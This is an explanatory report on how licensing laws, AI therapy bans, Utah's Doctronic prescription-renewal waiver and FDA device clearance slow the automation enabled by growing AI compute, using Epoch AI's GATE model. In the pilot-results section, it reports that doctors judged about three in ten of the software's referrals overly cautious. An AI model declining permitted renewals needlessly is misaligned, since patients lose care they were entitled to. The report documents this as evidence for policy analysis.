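# How licensing, regulation and safety review change the speed at which AI compute becomes automated work

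## How computing power becomes automated work, and where rules enter

AI developers use large numbers of specialised chips to train a model, then more chips to run it. The finished system might draft a contract, read a medical scan or steer a car. The computing power behind the leading systems has grown several-fold each year, and the range of work they can do has grown with it. How much of that work they actually do depends partly on the law. Licensing laws reserve certain tasks for qualified people. Regulators decide when a hospital may use a diagnostic program and when a car may drive without a person in it. Employment law, the European Union's AI Act and proposals to cap or tax AI also affect how fast computing power turns into automated work.

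Compute becomes automated work through a chain of steps that starts with investment in chips. Chips and better algorithms together make up effective compute. Developers use some of it to train models, which widens the range of tasks AI can do, and the rest to run the trained models, which supplies labour for those tasks. Firms adopt the systems, output rises, and part of the extra output pays for more chips. The research organisation Epoch AI put this chain into equations in *GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. GATE covers every link except adoption by firms. Instead of firms, it has a single imaginary planner who divides the world's output between consumption and investment to make people as well off as possible over time.

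### From investment to effective compute

Computing power is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one step of arithmetic. An Nvidia H100, the chip Epoch AI used as its benchmark, costs roughly $30,000 and performs about 10^15 FLOP a second, so each dollar spent on the chip buys around 10^18 FLOP a year. Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. The AI developer Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

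Spending does not buy chips at a constant rate. A new chip factory takes about two years to go from construction to production. Chip designers also compete for scarce inputs. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's advanced chip packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025. GATE therefore assumes that the cost of adding chips rises steeply with the speed of the build-up. It also assumes that 30% of the existing stock is lost each year to failure and obsolescence.

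Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Studies that *GATE* draws on found that the raw compute needed to reach a given accuracy halves every 9 to 16 months. Better algorithms improve chips already in service, whereas better hardware has to be installed first. If a government froze the stock of chips and algorithms kept improving at that pace, effective compute would still rise tenfold in two and a half to four and a half years. It might take longer, since researchers need chips to test new algorithms. Without a freeze, effective compute in the largest training runs would grow roughly twelvefold a year at the rates estimated in early 2025, which were four- to fivefold for physical compute and about threefold for algorithmic efficiency.

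Effective compute is a single number that does not separate advances that make existing abilities cheaper from those that open up new ones, as GATE acknowledges. Across five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of performance had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. That figure describes work AI could already do, not the speed at which AI reaches new work, for which GATE has a separate equation.

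### The automation function

The automatable share is the fraction of work tasks, between 0 and 1, that AI systems could do at a given date. In GATE it depends only on effective compute:

f = f_init + (1 − f_init) × (log C − log(T / 10^gap)) / gap

Here f is the automatable share and f_init is its starting value, the share of the world's work that computers could already do. C is the effective compute of the largest training run, adjusted upward for the extra ability a model gains when it runs for longer. T is the effective compute at which AI could do every task. The FLOP gap, written as gap, is the number of tenfold increases in effective compute between the start of substantial automation and full automation. Logarithms are base 10. The equation holds only while C is between T/10^gap and T. Below that range f stays at f_init, and above it f equals 1.

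With f_init at 0.10 and a gap of 4, the remaining 90% of tasks spread evenly over four tenfold steps, so that each step adds 22.5 percentage points:

| Effective compute | Automatable share |
|---|---|
| T / 10,000 | 10% |
| T / 1,000 | 32.5% |
| T / 100 | 55% |
| T / 10 | 77.5% |
| T | 100% |

If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a tenfold rise takes about eleven months and the whole climb a little under four years.

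GATE's default settings give a gentler slope. Epoch AI places T at 10^36.5 FLOP, based on comparisons with biological quantities such as the computation in a human brain, and allows anything from 10^33 to 10^41. It sets the gap at 55% of the tenfold steps between the largest training run at the start of 2025 (about 5 × 10^25 FLOP) and T, which gives 5.9 steps of about 15 points each. The developers say the evidence for the gap is weak. They chose the straight line for convenience, and GATE would run with any other curve.

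A further simplification matters more for law. GATE ranks tasks by how much compute they need without identifying them, but a statute covers specific tasks, which may well be ones that need little compute.

### Where the FLOP gap came from

In a 2023 report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson estimated how quickly AI would go from doing a fifth of the economy's cognitive tasks to doing all of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. The report introduced the "FLOP gap", which is how many times more effective compute AI would need to do all the tasks than to do a fifth of them. Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times, with anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible. The report then simulated how fast investment and research would supply that compute, and the median time to cross the gap was about three years.

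By Davidson's definition, AI can "readily perform" a task if organisations would profit from doing the engineering and changing their workflow, and could complete both within a year if they made it a priority. The definition does not require that the law would let them. Davidson also estimated that AI able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output if organisations deployed it wherever it was profitable. Rules affect whether organisations can do that. The report leaves out delays between developing a system and deploying it, and lists this as a limitation.

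Davidson's median date for AI able to do essentially all cognitive tasks was 2043, but newer inputs have moved the model's forecasts earlier. The original interactive version assumed that effective compute grew about 2.5-fold a year, and it reached full automation around 2040. Using the twelvefold rate instead moves that date to late 2034. Assuming as well that the systems of late 2024 could do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research moves it to late 2028. After a further allowance for the cost of ever-larger data centres, the scenarios run from 2026 to 2035, with a mean of 2030. The earliest of those dates has nearly passed without full automation, and the 2.5% figure, which alone shifts the date by six years, is more a judgement than a measurement. The shift towards earlier dates is therefore better supported than any particular year, and all of these dates are only for when AI could do the work.

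### Training, running and digital workers

Each year, GATE's planner divides one stock of effective compute between training AI models and running them. Once a model is trained, the developer can copy it onto any number of chips without training it again, but running it, which engineers call inference, uses compute every time.

*GATE* defines the number of "digital workers" on each task as the compute devoted to running AI on that task divided by the compute needed to match one human worker. By default, that requirement ranges from 10^15 FLOP a year for the easiest task, based on early programs that recognised printed characters, to 10^24 for the hardest, based on estimates of the human brain's computation. The default supply of compute for running AI at the start of 2025 is 10^28 FLOP a year. If all of it went to the easiest task, it would provide ten trillion digital workers. It would provide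 about 300 million on a task halfway up the scale and only 10,000 on the hardest, even if a model able to do that task already existed. AI may therefore be able to do a difficult job before there is enough compute for it to displace many people, and banning AI from that job would change little until more compute was available.

Actual supply is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips manufacturers will have shipped by the end of 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their date), or billions on efficient open models. GATE starts with a human labour force of 3.6 billion, so the frontier figure is about 1% to 5% of that by headcount. Headcount is a crude comparison because an agent can work through the night and may be fast at some tasks and very bad at others.

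Training and running compute can substitute for each other, up to a point. In GATE's default settings, AI can do a task that calls for ten times the training compute of the largest model by using a hundred times the minimum running compute. The limit is a hundred-thousandfold increase in running compute, which is equivalent to roughly 300 times more training compute. Tasks beyond that limit require a larger training run. A cap on training therefore slows growth in the range of tasks AI can do without entirely stopping it, because developers can partly compensate by running their models for longer.

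The defaults imply that AI at the start of 2025, with this allowance for longer running included, was about 2.4 orders of magnitude below the point where the automatable share begins to rise. At twelvefold growth a year, it would reach that point in early 2027, which looks late. In a survey of 1,106 employed US adults that Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos published in August 2026, one in five said AI was doing work they had once handed to a colleague or contractor. The survey does not measure what share of all tasks has moved to AI, but its results are hard to reconcile with a model in which nothing new has yet become automatable.

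### Why the remaining tasks hold back output

Most goods and services need many tasks done together. If software drafts legal filings a thousand times faster but the number of judges stays the same, the courts will not decide a thousand times as many cases. Filings pile up, each one is worth less, and judges' time becomes scarce. Economists call this the Baumol effect. They measure its strength with the elasticity of substitution, or how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When the elasticity is below 1, scarce tasks hold back total output. GATE's default is about 0.6.

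*GATE* illustrates the effect with an elasticity of two-thirds. If labour is spread evenly over all tasks, and the supply of labour for a third of them becomes infinite while nothing else changes, output rises to only 2.25 times its original level. The remaining two-thirds of the tasks limit output, however much compute goes into the first third.

Workers can loosen this limit by moving from automated tasks to the remaining ones. By default, GATE lets them do this immediately and at no cost, while its alternative setting lets nobody move. Reality is somewhere between the two, and licensing pushes it toward the second. A law that keeps AI out of a profession usually keeps out unlicensed people as well, so a translator who loses work to AI cannot immediately start work as a judge or a pharmacist.

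It remains uncertain how strong the drag is in practice. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) reported that it was weaker in GATE's simulations than they had expected. With default settings, world output could grow by more than 20% a year once AI had automated 30% of tasks. They then assumed all at once that investors capture only part of the benefits of research, that investors are unsure how far automation can go, and that workers cannot change tasks. Growth still reached 12% a year when 40% of tasks were automated.

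Potlogea and Ho both worked on GATE, but neither takes its figures literally. They thought it extremely unlikely that growth would reach the model's 23% for 2027. The simulations also have the world investing $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about fifty times the $500 billion then announced for OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project. Potlogea and Ho offer several possible reasons for this mismatch. One is that investors expect regulatory barriers to AI adoption, though the two could not tell how much of the difference this explains. If this explanation is right, a rule can slow automation before the rule exists, by making chips look like a worse purchase. Epoch AI advises using the model for its qualitative dynamics and treats its outputs as conditional on its assumptions. For studying regulation, too, the order of the links in GATE is more useful than its growth rates.

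### What policy GATE can represent

Users can already model three kinds of policy in GATE. They can cap the size of training runs to simulate regulation of advanced AI, or tax hardware purchases, which slows the growth of the chip stock. They can also subsidize or tax research through a setting called the R&D wedge, which scales the return that the planner expects from spending on better chips and algorithms. An economist who reviewed the model for Epoch AI wanted more policy options, and said that adding taxes and subsidies on investment would take little work and could have large effects on timing.

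All of these policies act at the start of the chain, on the quantity of compute or the money behind it. Rules about who may do which job act at the other end, and GATE does not model them. *GATE* lists regulations that restrict automation in certain occupations, such as lawyers and judges, among the bottlenecks that later versions might add. The model also leaves out the spread of technology through firms and bargaining in real markets. Its planner assigns AI to a task as soon as the benefit exceeds the cost, without needing an employer's agreement or a regulator's approval.

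One optional setting offers a partial workaround. It sets what investors believe is the largest share of tasks AI will ever be able to do. Epoch AI explains that if the most optimistic belief is 80%, the simulated economy never automates more than 80% of tasks. A law that reserved a fifth of all tasks for people would limit the total in much the same way. But the setting always excludes the tasks that need the most compute, while a real law might reserve some that AI could have done years earlier. In that case, the law would start limiting automation much earlier than the simulation suggests.

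### Three shares, and five ways a rule can act

Potlogea and Ho note in a footnote that by full automation they mean AI that can do every task, whether or not it is doing them all. Accounting for law means also distinguishing what AI is allowed to do, which gives three quantities. The automatable share is f, as above. The permitted share is the fraction of tasks that AI systems both can do and are legally allowed to do. The automated share is the fraction they actually do. The permitted share can never exceed the automatable share, and the automated share can exceed the permitted share only if someone evades the rules.

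Suppose AI could do 55% of tasks, the law permits it to do 45%, and firms have so far automated 20%. Repealing every restriction would change little at first, because firms could already legally automate more than they have. Once adoption reaches 45%, the same restrictions would prevent any further automation. A rule may therefore look harmless for years while adoption is slow. People may also blame it for slow adoption caused by cost or habit.

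A rule can act on these shares in five ways. The bluntest is exclusion, which reserves a task for humans whatever the technology can do. This removes the task from the permitted share, and adding compute does not restore it.

A human sign-off rule allows AI to do a task but requires a person to check or approve the result. The task counts as permitted, but human time still limits how much of it gets done. If checking takes a tenth of the time that the work used to take, one person can handle ten times as much, and adding more digital workers does not increase that amount. The limit rises only if checking gets faster or the law requires less of it.

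A review lag is the time between a system being able to do a task and being allowed to do it. The faster the technology improves, the more automation a lag holds back. In the illustration with a gap of 4, twelvefold annual growth in effective compute raises the automatable share by about 24 percentage points a year, so a one-year lag on every new task keeps the permitted share about 24 points behind. At half that pace, the same lag would keep it about 12 points behind. Unlike an exclusion, a lag only delays automation, so the permitted share catches up a year after AI can do everything.

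Added costs include audits, record-keeping, insurance and taxes on automation. They don't change the permitted share, but they do affect the firm's decision, since a firm hands a task to AI only if the system and the compliance together cost less than the employee. A levy set as a percentage of computing costs shrinks as AI gets cheaper, which has lately happened very quickly, but the hours a compliance officer must spend on a requirement don't fall in the same way.

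The fifth way is a limit on compute itself. It directly lowers the automatable share, which lowers the ceiling on the other two. If the limit covers running AI as well as training it, it also reduces the number of digital workers available for tasks that AI can already do. Unlike the other four ways, a compute limit does not require anyone to specify a task, a product or a use, so it also slows automation in work that no legislator has thought about.

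## Professional licences: bans on AI therapy and a waiver for prescription renewals

An occupational licence is a government's permission to do work that people without one may not do. In the United States, state governments issue most licences. The legislature defines a profession by statute, and a licensing agency or a board of practitioners decides who qualifies and sets the detailed rules. Lawyers call the work a licence covers its scope of practice. Anyone who does that work without a licence commits unauthorised practice, for which the state can impose a fine, seek a court order or, in some professions, bring criminal charges. A licence-holder who breaks the rules can lose the licence.

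Around 1960 about 5% of US workers needed a licence, and by 2020 about a quarter did. The law reserves less than a quarter of all work for licence holders, though, because they spend part of their day on tasks anyone may do, such as billing a psychologist's patients.

Most licensing laws were written before any software could do the licensed work, and few of the legislators who voted for them had AI in mind. The laws still exclude software because only a person can qualify for a licence. States have recently begun to decide deliberately whether to allow AI to do this work. Several have banned it from giving therapy, while Utah has agreed to let a company's software renew prescriptions.

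### What Illinois forbids and allows

Seven states had banned AI therapy chatbots by November 2026, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026): Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. About 32 million people live in them, a little under a tenth of the US population. In Illinois, the largest of the seven, the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* took effect when Governor JB Pritzker signed it on August 4, 2025.

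Section 20 of the Act contains two prohibitions. One bars any individual or company from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public in Illinois, including over the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The other limits how those professionals may use AI. They may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect emotions or mental states, and they must review and approve any recommendations or treatment plans it generates.

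The Act defines therapeutic communication broadly. It includes offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress, if this happens in a clinical or professional setting and is meant to address a mental health concern. A clinic's automated booking assistant could meet this definition by comforting a caller.

Therapists may still use AI to schedule appointments, process bills and insurance claims, and draft messages about logistics. They may also use it to prepare client records and therapy notes, look for trends in anonymised data if a professional reviews the analysis, and find outside services for a client. If a therapist records or transcribes a session and uses AI for any task in this second group, the client must first agree in writing to that specific use. Accepting general terms of service does not count. The therapist remains fully responsible for whatever the system produces.

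The Act's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so its limits on how professionals use AI appear not to apply to psychiatrists, who are regulated under the medical licensing law instead.

The Act mostly bars AI from therapy, but it allows AI in treatment plans with human sign-off and in paperwork without restriction. If a therapist spent a quarter of the week on notes and billing, and AI took over all of it, the therapist could legally see a third more clients. After that, better AI would add little, because the Act has no expiry date and no test that a system could pass to be allowed to do more.

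The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can investigate suspected violations and, after a hearing, impose a fine of up to $10,000 for each one, depending on the harm and the circumstances. How much this deters a company depends on what counts as one violation, which the Act does not specify. A thousand banned conversations could cost a company $10 million if each counted separately, but no more than $10,000 if the whole service counted as one violation, which would have little effect on a large AI developer.

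California, with about 39 million people, came close to joining the seven, which would have more than doubled the population under such bans. The California Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development's *Mental health professionals* (2026) describes Senate Bill 903 as it stood in April. The bill would have barred anyone from using, advertising or offering psychotherapy services, including through AI, unless a licensed health professional conducted them. Professionals could still have used AI for limited administrative and supplementary work. According to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026), the Assembly passed the bill by 74 votes to 1 and the Senate by 40 to 0, but the governor vetoed it on September 30. Those margins far exceed the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and LegiScan lists the Senate's consideration of the veto as still pending. Even without the bill, a firm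 that sold AI psychotherapy in California would be taking a legal risk, because the state's position is that its existing licensing rules apply to companies using AI.

Even a perfectly enforced ban on AI in one occupation barely lowers the national permitted share. Suppose therapy made up 0.5% of the country's work by value. A ban in states with a tenth of the population would then lower the permitted share by 0.05 percentage points. In the earlier illustration, the automatable share grows by 24 points a year, which is more than 0.05 points a day. Therapy bans matter to the pace of automation mainly because legislators could copy them for larger occupations.

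### Leakage to general chatbots

The effect is smaller still if people have the same conversation with a different program. Section 35 of the Illinois Act exempts self-help materials that are available to the public and "do not purport to offer therapy". Suppose someone asks a general-purpose chatbot, which its developer has never marketed as therapy, for help with panic attacks. The developer could argue that the exemption covers the chatbot, and that no clinical or professional setting is involved. A regulator could answer that the Act defines therapy as any service provided to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental health, and that a developer who knows people use the chatbot for this is providing such a service. The developer's argument seems stronger under the present wording, because so much of the Act depends on what a company offers and advertises.

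People who cannot get a therapy appointment are among those most likely to turn to a chatbot. *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, published by Senator Steve Padilla's office when SB 903 passed, reported that nearly a third of Californians lived in areas with too few mental health providers and that a growing number of people were using chatbots for mental health. Padilla, who wrote the bill, concluded that the state should act. But banning products sold as therapy would not add therapists, and people in those areas could still use general chatbots on their phones.

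A ban may even push people towards products made with less care. A developer that builds a dedicated therapy service, with clinical trials and a therapist on call, has to describe it as therapy and so falls under the Illinois Act. One that offers a general chatbot without mentioning mental health probably doesn't.

Leakage also makes the bans hard to represent in an economic model. A model that removes therapy from the share of work AI is permitted to do will understate how much therapy AI provides. National statistics will understate it too, because conversations with general chatbots aren't recorded as counselling.

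Utah has tried to regulate chatbots that might stray into licensed therapy instead of banning them. In 2024 the state made an agreement with ElizaChat, the maker of a mental health app. If the app's conversations become therapy that requires a licence, the company has 30 days to correct the app and must connect those users with licensed therapists (TechBuzz News, 2024). The agreement accepts that this will sometimes happen, which is probably realistic because a conversation can turn into therapy partway through.

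### Utah's waiver for prescription renewals

The ElizaChat agreement came from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the state legislature created in 2024. The office can adjust how a rule applies to one company's product for a limited time. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, this requires the agreement of the agency that regulates the industry.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's most disputed agreement is with Doctronic, a company that runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors for $39. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets Doctronic's software authorise a pharmacist to renew a Utah resident's prescription. Although the title calls it a draft, all the parties signed it in October 2025, and the service went live in January 2026.

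Under the agreement, the state's Division of Professional Licensing promises not to act against Doctronic for practising without a licence, but the licensing statutes it enforces stay the same. It makes the same promise to any doctor whose only role is as the named prescriber on a renewal that the software handled. The agreement lasts 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more. The office or the company can end it at any time, for any reason, and Doctronic then loses its protection. A company deciding how much to spend on automating renewals has to allow for that risk.

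The agreed list has 192 entries, including blood-pressure pills, statins, antidepressants, contraceptives, blood thinners and the diabetes drug metformin, along with products that Americans can buy without a prescription, such as melatonin and vitamin E. The software may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a new treatment or change a dose. According to the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list leaves out controlled substances, injectables, short-course antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is looser than it sounds, because the software may renew metformin, for which the memorandum cites kidney tests as relevant, and statins, for which it cites liver tests.

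A patient who wants a renewal first proves who they are and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records. It then asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other medicines and allergies, and either approves the renewal or refers the case to a doctor. The pharmacist can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can also refer it to a doctor, and the patient can ask for a doctor at any point.

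The doctor's part in approved renewals shrinks over three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Reviews every decision afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | Reviews 5–10% of renewals each month |

The agreement names the measures for each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no pass mark for any of them, so officials decide when the evidence is good enough. Seven months into the partnership, the pilot was still in Phase One and a doctor was still approving each renewal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Utah had in practice moved the task from exclusion to human sign-off, with a path to looser oversight. Fierce Healthcare describes Phase Two as a check on 10% of cases,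 which would be much lighter than the review of every decision set out in the signed agreement.

### What the pilot has found so far

In the first five months, Fierce Healthcare reported, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In most of the others, they wanted more information, and a second doctor then looked at the case. At least one doctor approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The software declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and doctors thought about three in ten of the clinical referrals they reviewed were overly cautious. If the same rates held in Phase Three, doctors would still see roughly a third of all requests, including both the referrals and the monthly sample.

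These numbers are encouraging for a tool that works under supervision, but they are weak evidence for removing the supervision. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent review. The 97% figure also uses a generous standard, since one favourable opinion out of two is enough. In a June 2026 letter, the American College of Physicians objected that agreement between the software and its reviewers does not by itself show that the tool is safe to use unsupervised. Two doctors who rely on the same incomplete record can both make a mistake because of the missing information.

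The first two phases are also too small to rule out rare harms. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that neither the company nor the public had told the office of any serious safety incident. But even if none of the 250 patients in Phase One were harmed, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about one in 80, at the usual 95% confidence level. If none of the 1,250 patients in the first two phases were harmed, that upper limit would fall to about one in 400. Millions of people take the drugs on the list, so neither result would rule out serious harm to many of them.

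The evidence of benefit is weaker. The office had received anecdotes about round-the-clock service, help in several languages and more thorough medical histories, but it had no robust data because it had postponed measuring most benefits until later phases. Outside testers who tried to misuse the software found potential vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

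In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed tightening the pilot. It wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list, and to require screening questions before every refill of some blood thinners, with a doctor's visit at about day 90 and a doctor's review twice a year after that. It considered requiring access to the patient's full medical record but decided against it, partly because an estimated 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and might lose access to the service. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to connect their records, and that it note the reason when they refuse. The extra visits would add human time back into the task for some drugs, so a single figure for how far AI has automated prescription renewal would hide differences between drugs.

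### Who is liable, and whether federal law allows it

Licensing normally ties each decision to a person whom the patient can sue and the state can discipline. Under the Utah agreement, the state cannot discipline the doctor named on the prescription for relying on the software in the permitted way. Patients keep all their legal remedies, and Doctronic must cover any claims against the state bodies that arise from its work.

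On paper, the company takes on the responsibility, but its terms of service denied that Doctronic could be liable for malpractice or that using it created a doctor–patient relationship. They also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. If the company bears full liability, insurance adds to the cost of automation, and its price would depend on how often patients are harmed.

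Utah can waive only its own rules, and the agreement leaves Doctronic subject to federal law. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software, while the states regulate the practice of medicine. Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine. They would not tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that this use of AI meets the definition of a device in the FDA's guidance. A *New England Journal of Medicine* article quoted by the advocacy group Public Citizen reached a similar but more tentative conclusion.

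The critics' reading is the more natural one, since the software decides on treatment. That reading has no practical effect for now, because the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The pilot therefore depends on two regulators choosing not to enforce their rules, and either could change course without new legislation.

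It is also unclear whether a pharmacy in another state may accept a renewal that AI issued under Utah's policy, a question the law firm Quarles raises in *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*. Many states have never addressed the point, and Oregon has barred any "nonhuman entity" from using a nursing title since January 2026. Even so, the approach is spreading. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Utah's programme also included pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on. Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona, and Texas and Wyoming have similar waiver programmes.

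In an economic model, a waiver of this kind turns an exclusion into a review lag. The lag has no fixed length because the state sets no pass mark, and either party can restore the exclusion by ending the agreement. A modeller could give the task a yearly chance of moving to the next phase and a smaller chance of being excluded again. Both numbers would be guesses, because there are only a few recent pilots to base them on.

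### Legal practice

Much of a lawyer's work is reading and writing, which AI systems do comparatively well, but the law reserves a good deal of it for licensed lawyers. A company whose software advises a client on a particular case risks being accused of unauthorised practice of law. Better software does not remove that risk, because only a person can join the bar. Lawyers themselves may use AI, and California's 2026 limits concern how they do so. Such limits assume that a lawyer remains involved and is responsible for the result. AI can then reduce the hours a case takes without replacing the lawyer, but this does little for a client who cannot afford even the reduced hours.

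### Patients or incumbents

Defenders of licensing point out that patients and clients often cannot judge the quality of what they are buying and may discover a mistake too late. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) made this case in April when it asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. It argued that every refill requires a new clinical judgement about doses, side effects and whether the drug still works, and that without one a patient may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service was live, although Doctronic's proposal had presented the pilot as a chance for the board to learn and shape policy.

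Critics reply that licensing boards consist largely of people whose incomes depend on the rule. Eleven of the Utah board's 14 members signed the letter, all of them physicians or physician assistants. Their profession gives them an interest in the outcome, but also the knowledge to spot a dangerous drug on a list. Some of their concerns were evidently valid. The office proposed removing flecainide after members of the state's medicine and pharmacy boards had publicly raised worries about drugs of that type.

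The state refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials pointed out that doctors were reviewing every renewal, that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the board's role was advisory. The profession therefore could not decide for itself whether AI may do this work. In a state where the licensing board has that power, the same proposal might never have reached a trial. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

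The critics' strongest point is that ordinary renewals are often less careful than the board describes. The office's memorandum notes that clinicians commonly work through queues of refill requests without much individual review. Most states also let pharmacists extend some prescriptions when they cannot reach the prescriber, and Utah allows a 30-day emergency supply on this basis. Holding AI to a standard that people do not meet would protect incumbents more than patients. But the memorandum also concedes that the comparison is imperfect. A pharmacist at least talks to the patient in person, and the long-term conditions that Doctronic handles are the ones for which up-to-date test results matter most.

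Both sides can also point to harm from the other's preferred rule. The memorandum cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans a year die in connection with not taking their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, attributes roughly 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, which at face value would be about 37,500 deaths. But his category includes people who cannot afford the drug, whom faster renewals would not help. Others stop taking a medicine for reasons unrelated to renewals. The number of deaths that automated renewals could prevent must therefore be well below 37,500, and nobody has yet measured it.

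The only purpose stated in the Illinois Act is consumer protection, but according to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025), the law was also meant to protect the jobs of the state's thousands of behavioural health providers. Both aims support the ban today. If AI therapy became demonstrably safe, protecting patients would no longer justify the ban, but the case for it as job protection would be stronger than before. Illinois has no procedure for deciding whether AI is safe enough, short of passing another law, whereas Utah has one, though its standard is loosely defined.

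### Licences and displaced workers

Licences also keep out people who have lost work to AI elsewhere, because they must first qualify, which takes years in professions such as medicine and law. An extra place on a three-year course only starts to relieve a shortage three years later.

As AI takes over other work, workers for tasks reserved to licence holders become scarce, so licences restrict entry to the work where displaced workers would be most useful. Employment law can slow dismissals, but licensing affects where people can work afterwards.

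As an extreme case, suppose that a quarter of workers hold licences and spend half their time on reserved tasks, so that the law reserves an eighth of all work for licensed people. Suppose also that AI supplies unlimited labour for everything else, and that the elasticity of substitution is two-thirds, as in the GATE illustration. Output can then rise to at most 64 times its original level if nobody can move into the reserved work, and 512 times if every displaced worker can. For any reserved share r, these limits are 1/r² and 1/r³.

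The economy would be far from either limit for a long time, and a licence delays newcomers without excluding all of them. The half-time figure is also an assumption. But the comparison shows that a model should treat a licence as two separate settings, one for which tasks are closed to AI and one for how quickly people can enter the profession. A state could change one without the other, for example by continuing to bar AI from therapy while making it much quicker to qualify as a therapist. That would ease the bottleneck without changing the permitted share.

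## Medical imaging: device clearance and the required human reader

Doctors still read almost every X-ray, CT scan and other medical image, even though the work looks well suited to AI. The images are digital, and later tests often show whether a reading was right. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret these images. A year later researchers released CheXNet, which detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*.

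In medical imaging, the doctor needs a license and the software needs permission from the FDA, which treats it as a medical device. Other laws and payment rules require a qualified person to read the image, so a developer may be unable to replace the doctor even after the FDA clears its product.

### How the FDA clears AI devices

Most developers use a route called 510(k), named after a section of federal law. They show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, usually without running a new clinical trial. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can go through De Novo review, and later products can then claim equivalence to it. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective.

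| Route | FDA's target for a decision | AI devices listed, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 90 days | 1,553 |
| De Novo | 150 days | 40 |
| Premarket approval | 180 days, or 320 with an outside panel | 21 |

The targets exclude the time a developer spends answering the FDA's questions. With that time included, the agency aims to average 112 days on a 510(k).

*The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) counts 1,614 devices, of which 1,230 were in radiology. It reports 6 new authorisations in 2015 and 335 in 2025. The software firm IntuitionLabs notes that the FDA's list is incomplete because the agency compiles it by searching public summaries for AI-related terms.

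The review lag is therefore short for software that resembles an existing product. In the earlier illustration, the automatable share grows by 24 percentage points a year, so a 112-day delay on every task would keep the permitted share about 7 points behind.

Clearance takes much longer for new kinds of software. Mesko found no device on the September 2026 list that used generative AI, nearly four years after ChatGPT's release. In August, the FDA (2026) was still asking the public how to assess the risks of such devices. In June, it had given a "breakthrough" designation to First Read, an Aidoc program that drafts reports on chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). The designation gives the company closer contact with reviewers and a faster review, but not permission to sell the program. The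 FDA has been quicker to clear broad models that do a familiar job. In September, it cleared a DeepHealth chest X-ray tool built on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many uses. The tool marks suspected abnormalities, which Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes as computer-aided detection.

A developer needs a new clearance for any change to a device that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Mousa says that having to seek approval again after retraining is one reason medical products lag behind the best AI. In December 2022, Congress loosened this rule by letting developers submit a "predetermined change control plan", which lists the changes they expect to make and how they will test each one. If the FDA accepts the plan, the developer can make those changes without applying again. The plan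 has to stay within the device's intended use, so a company cannot use one to turn a detection aid into a program that reads images alone.

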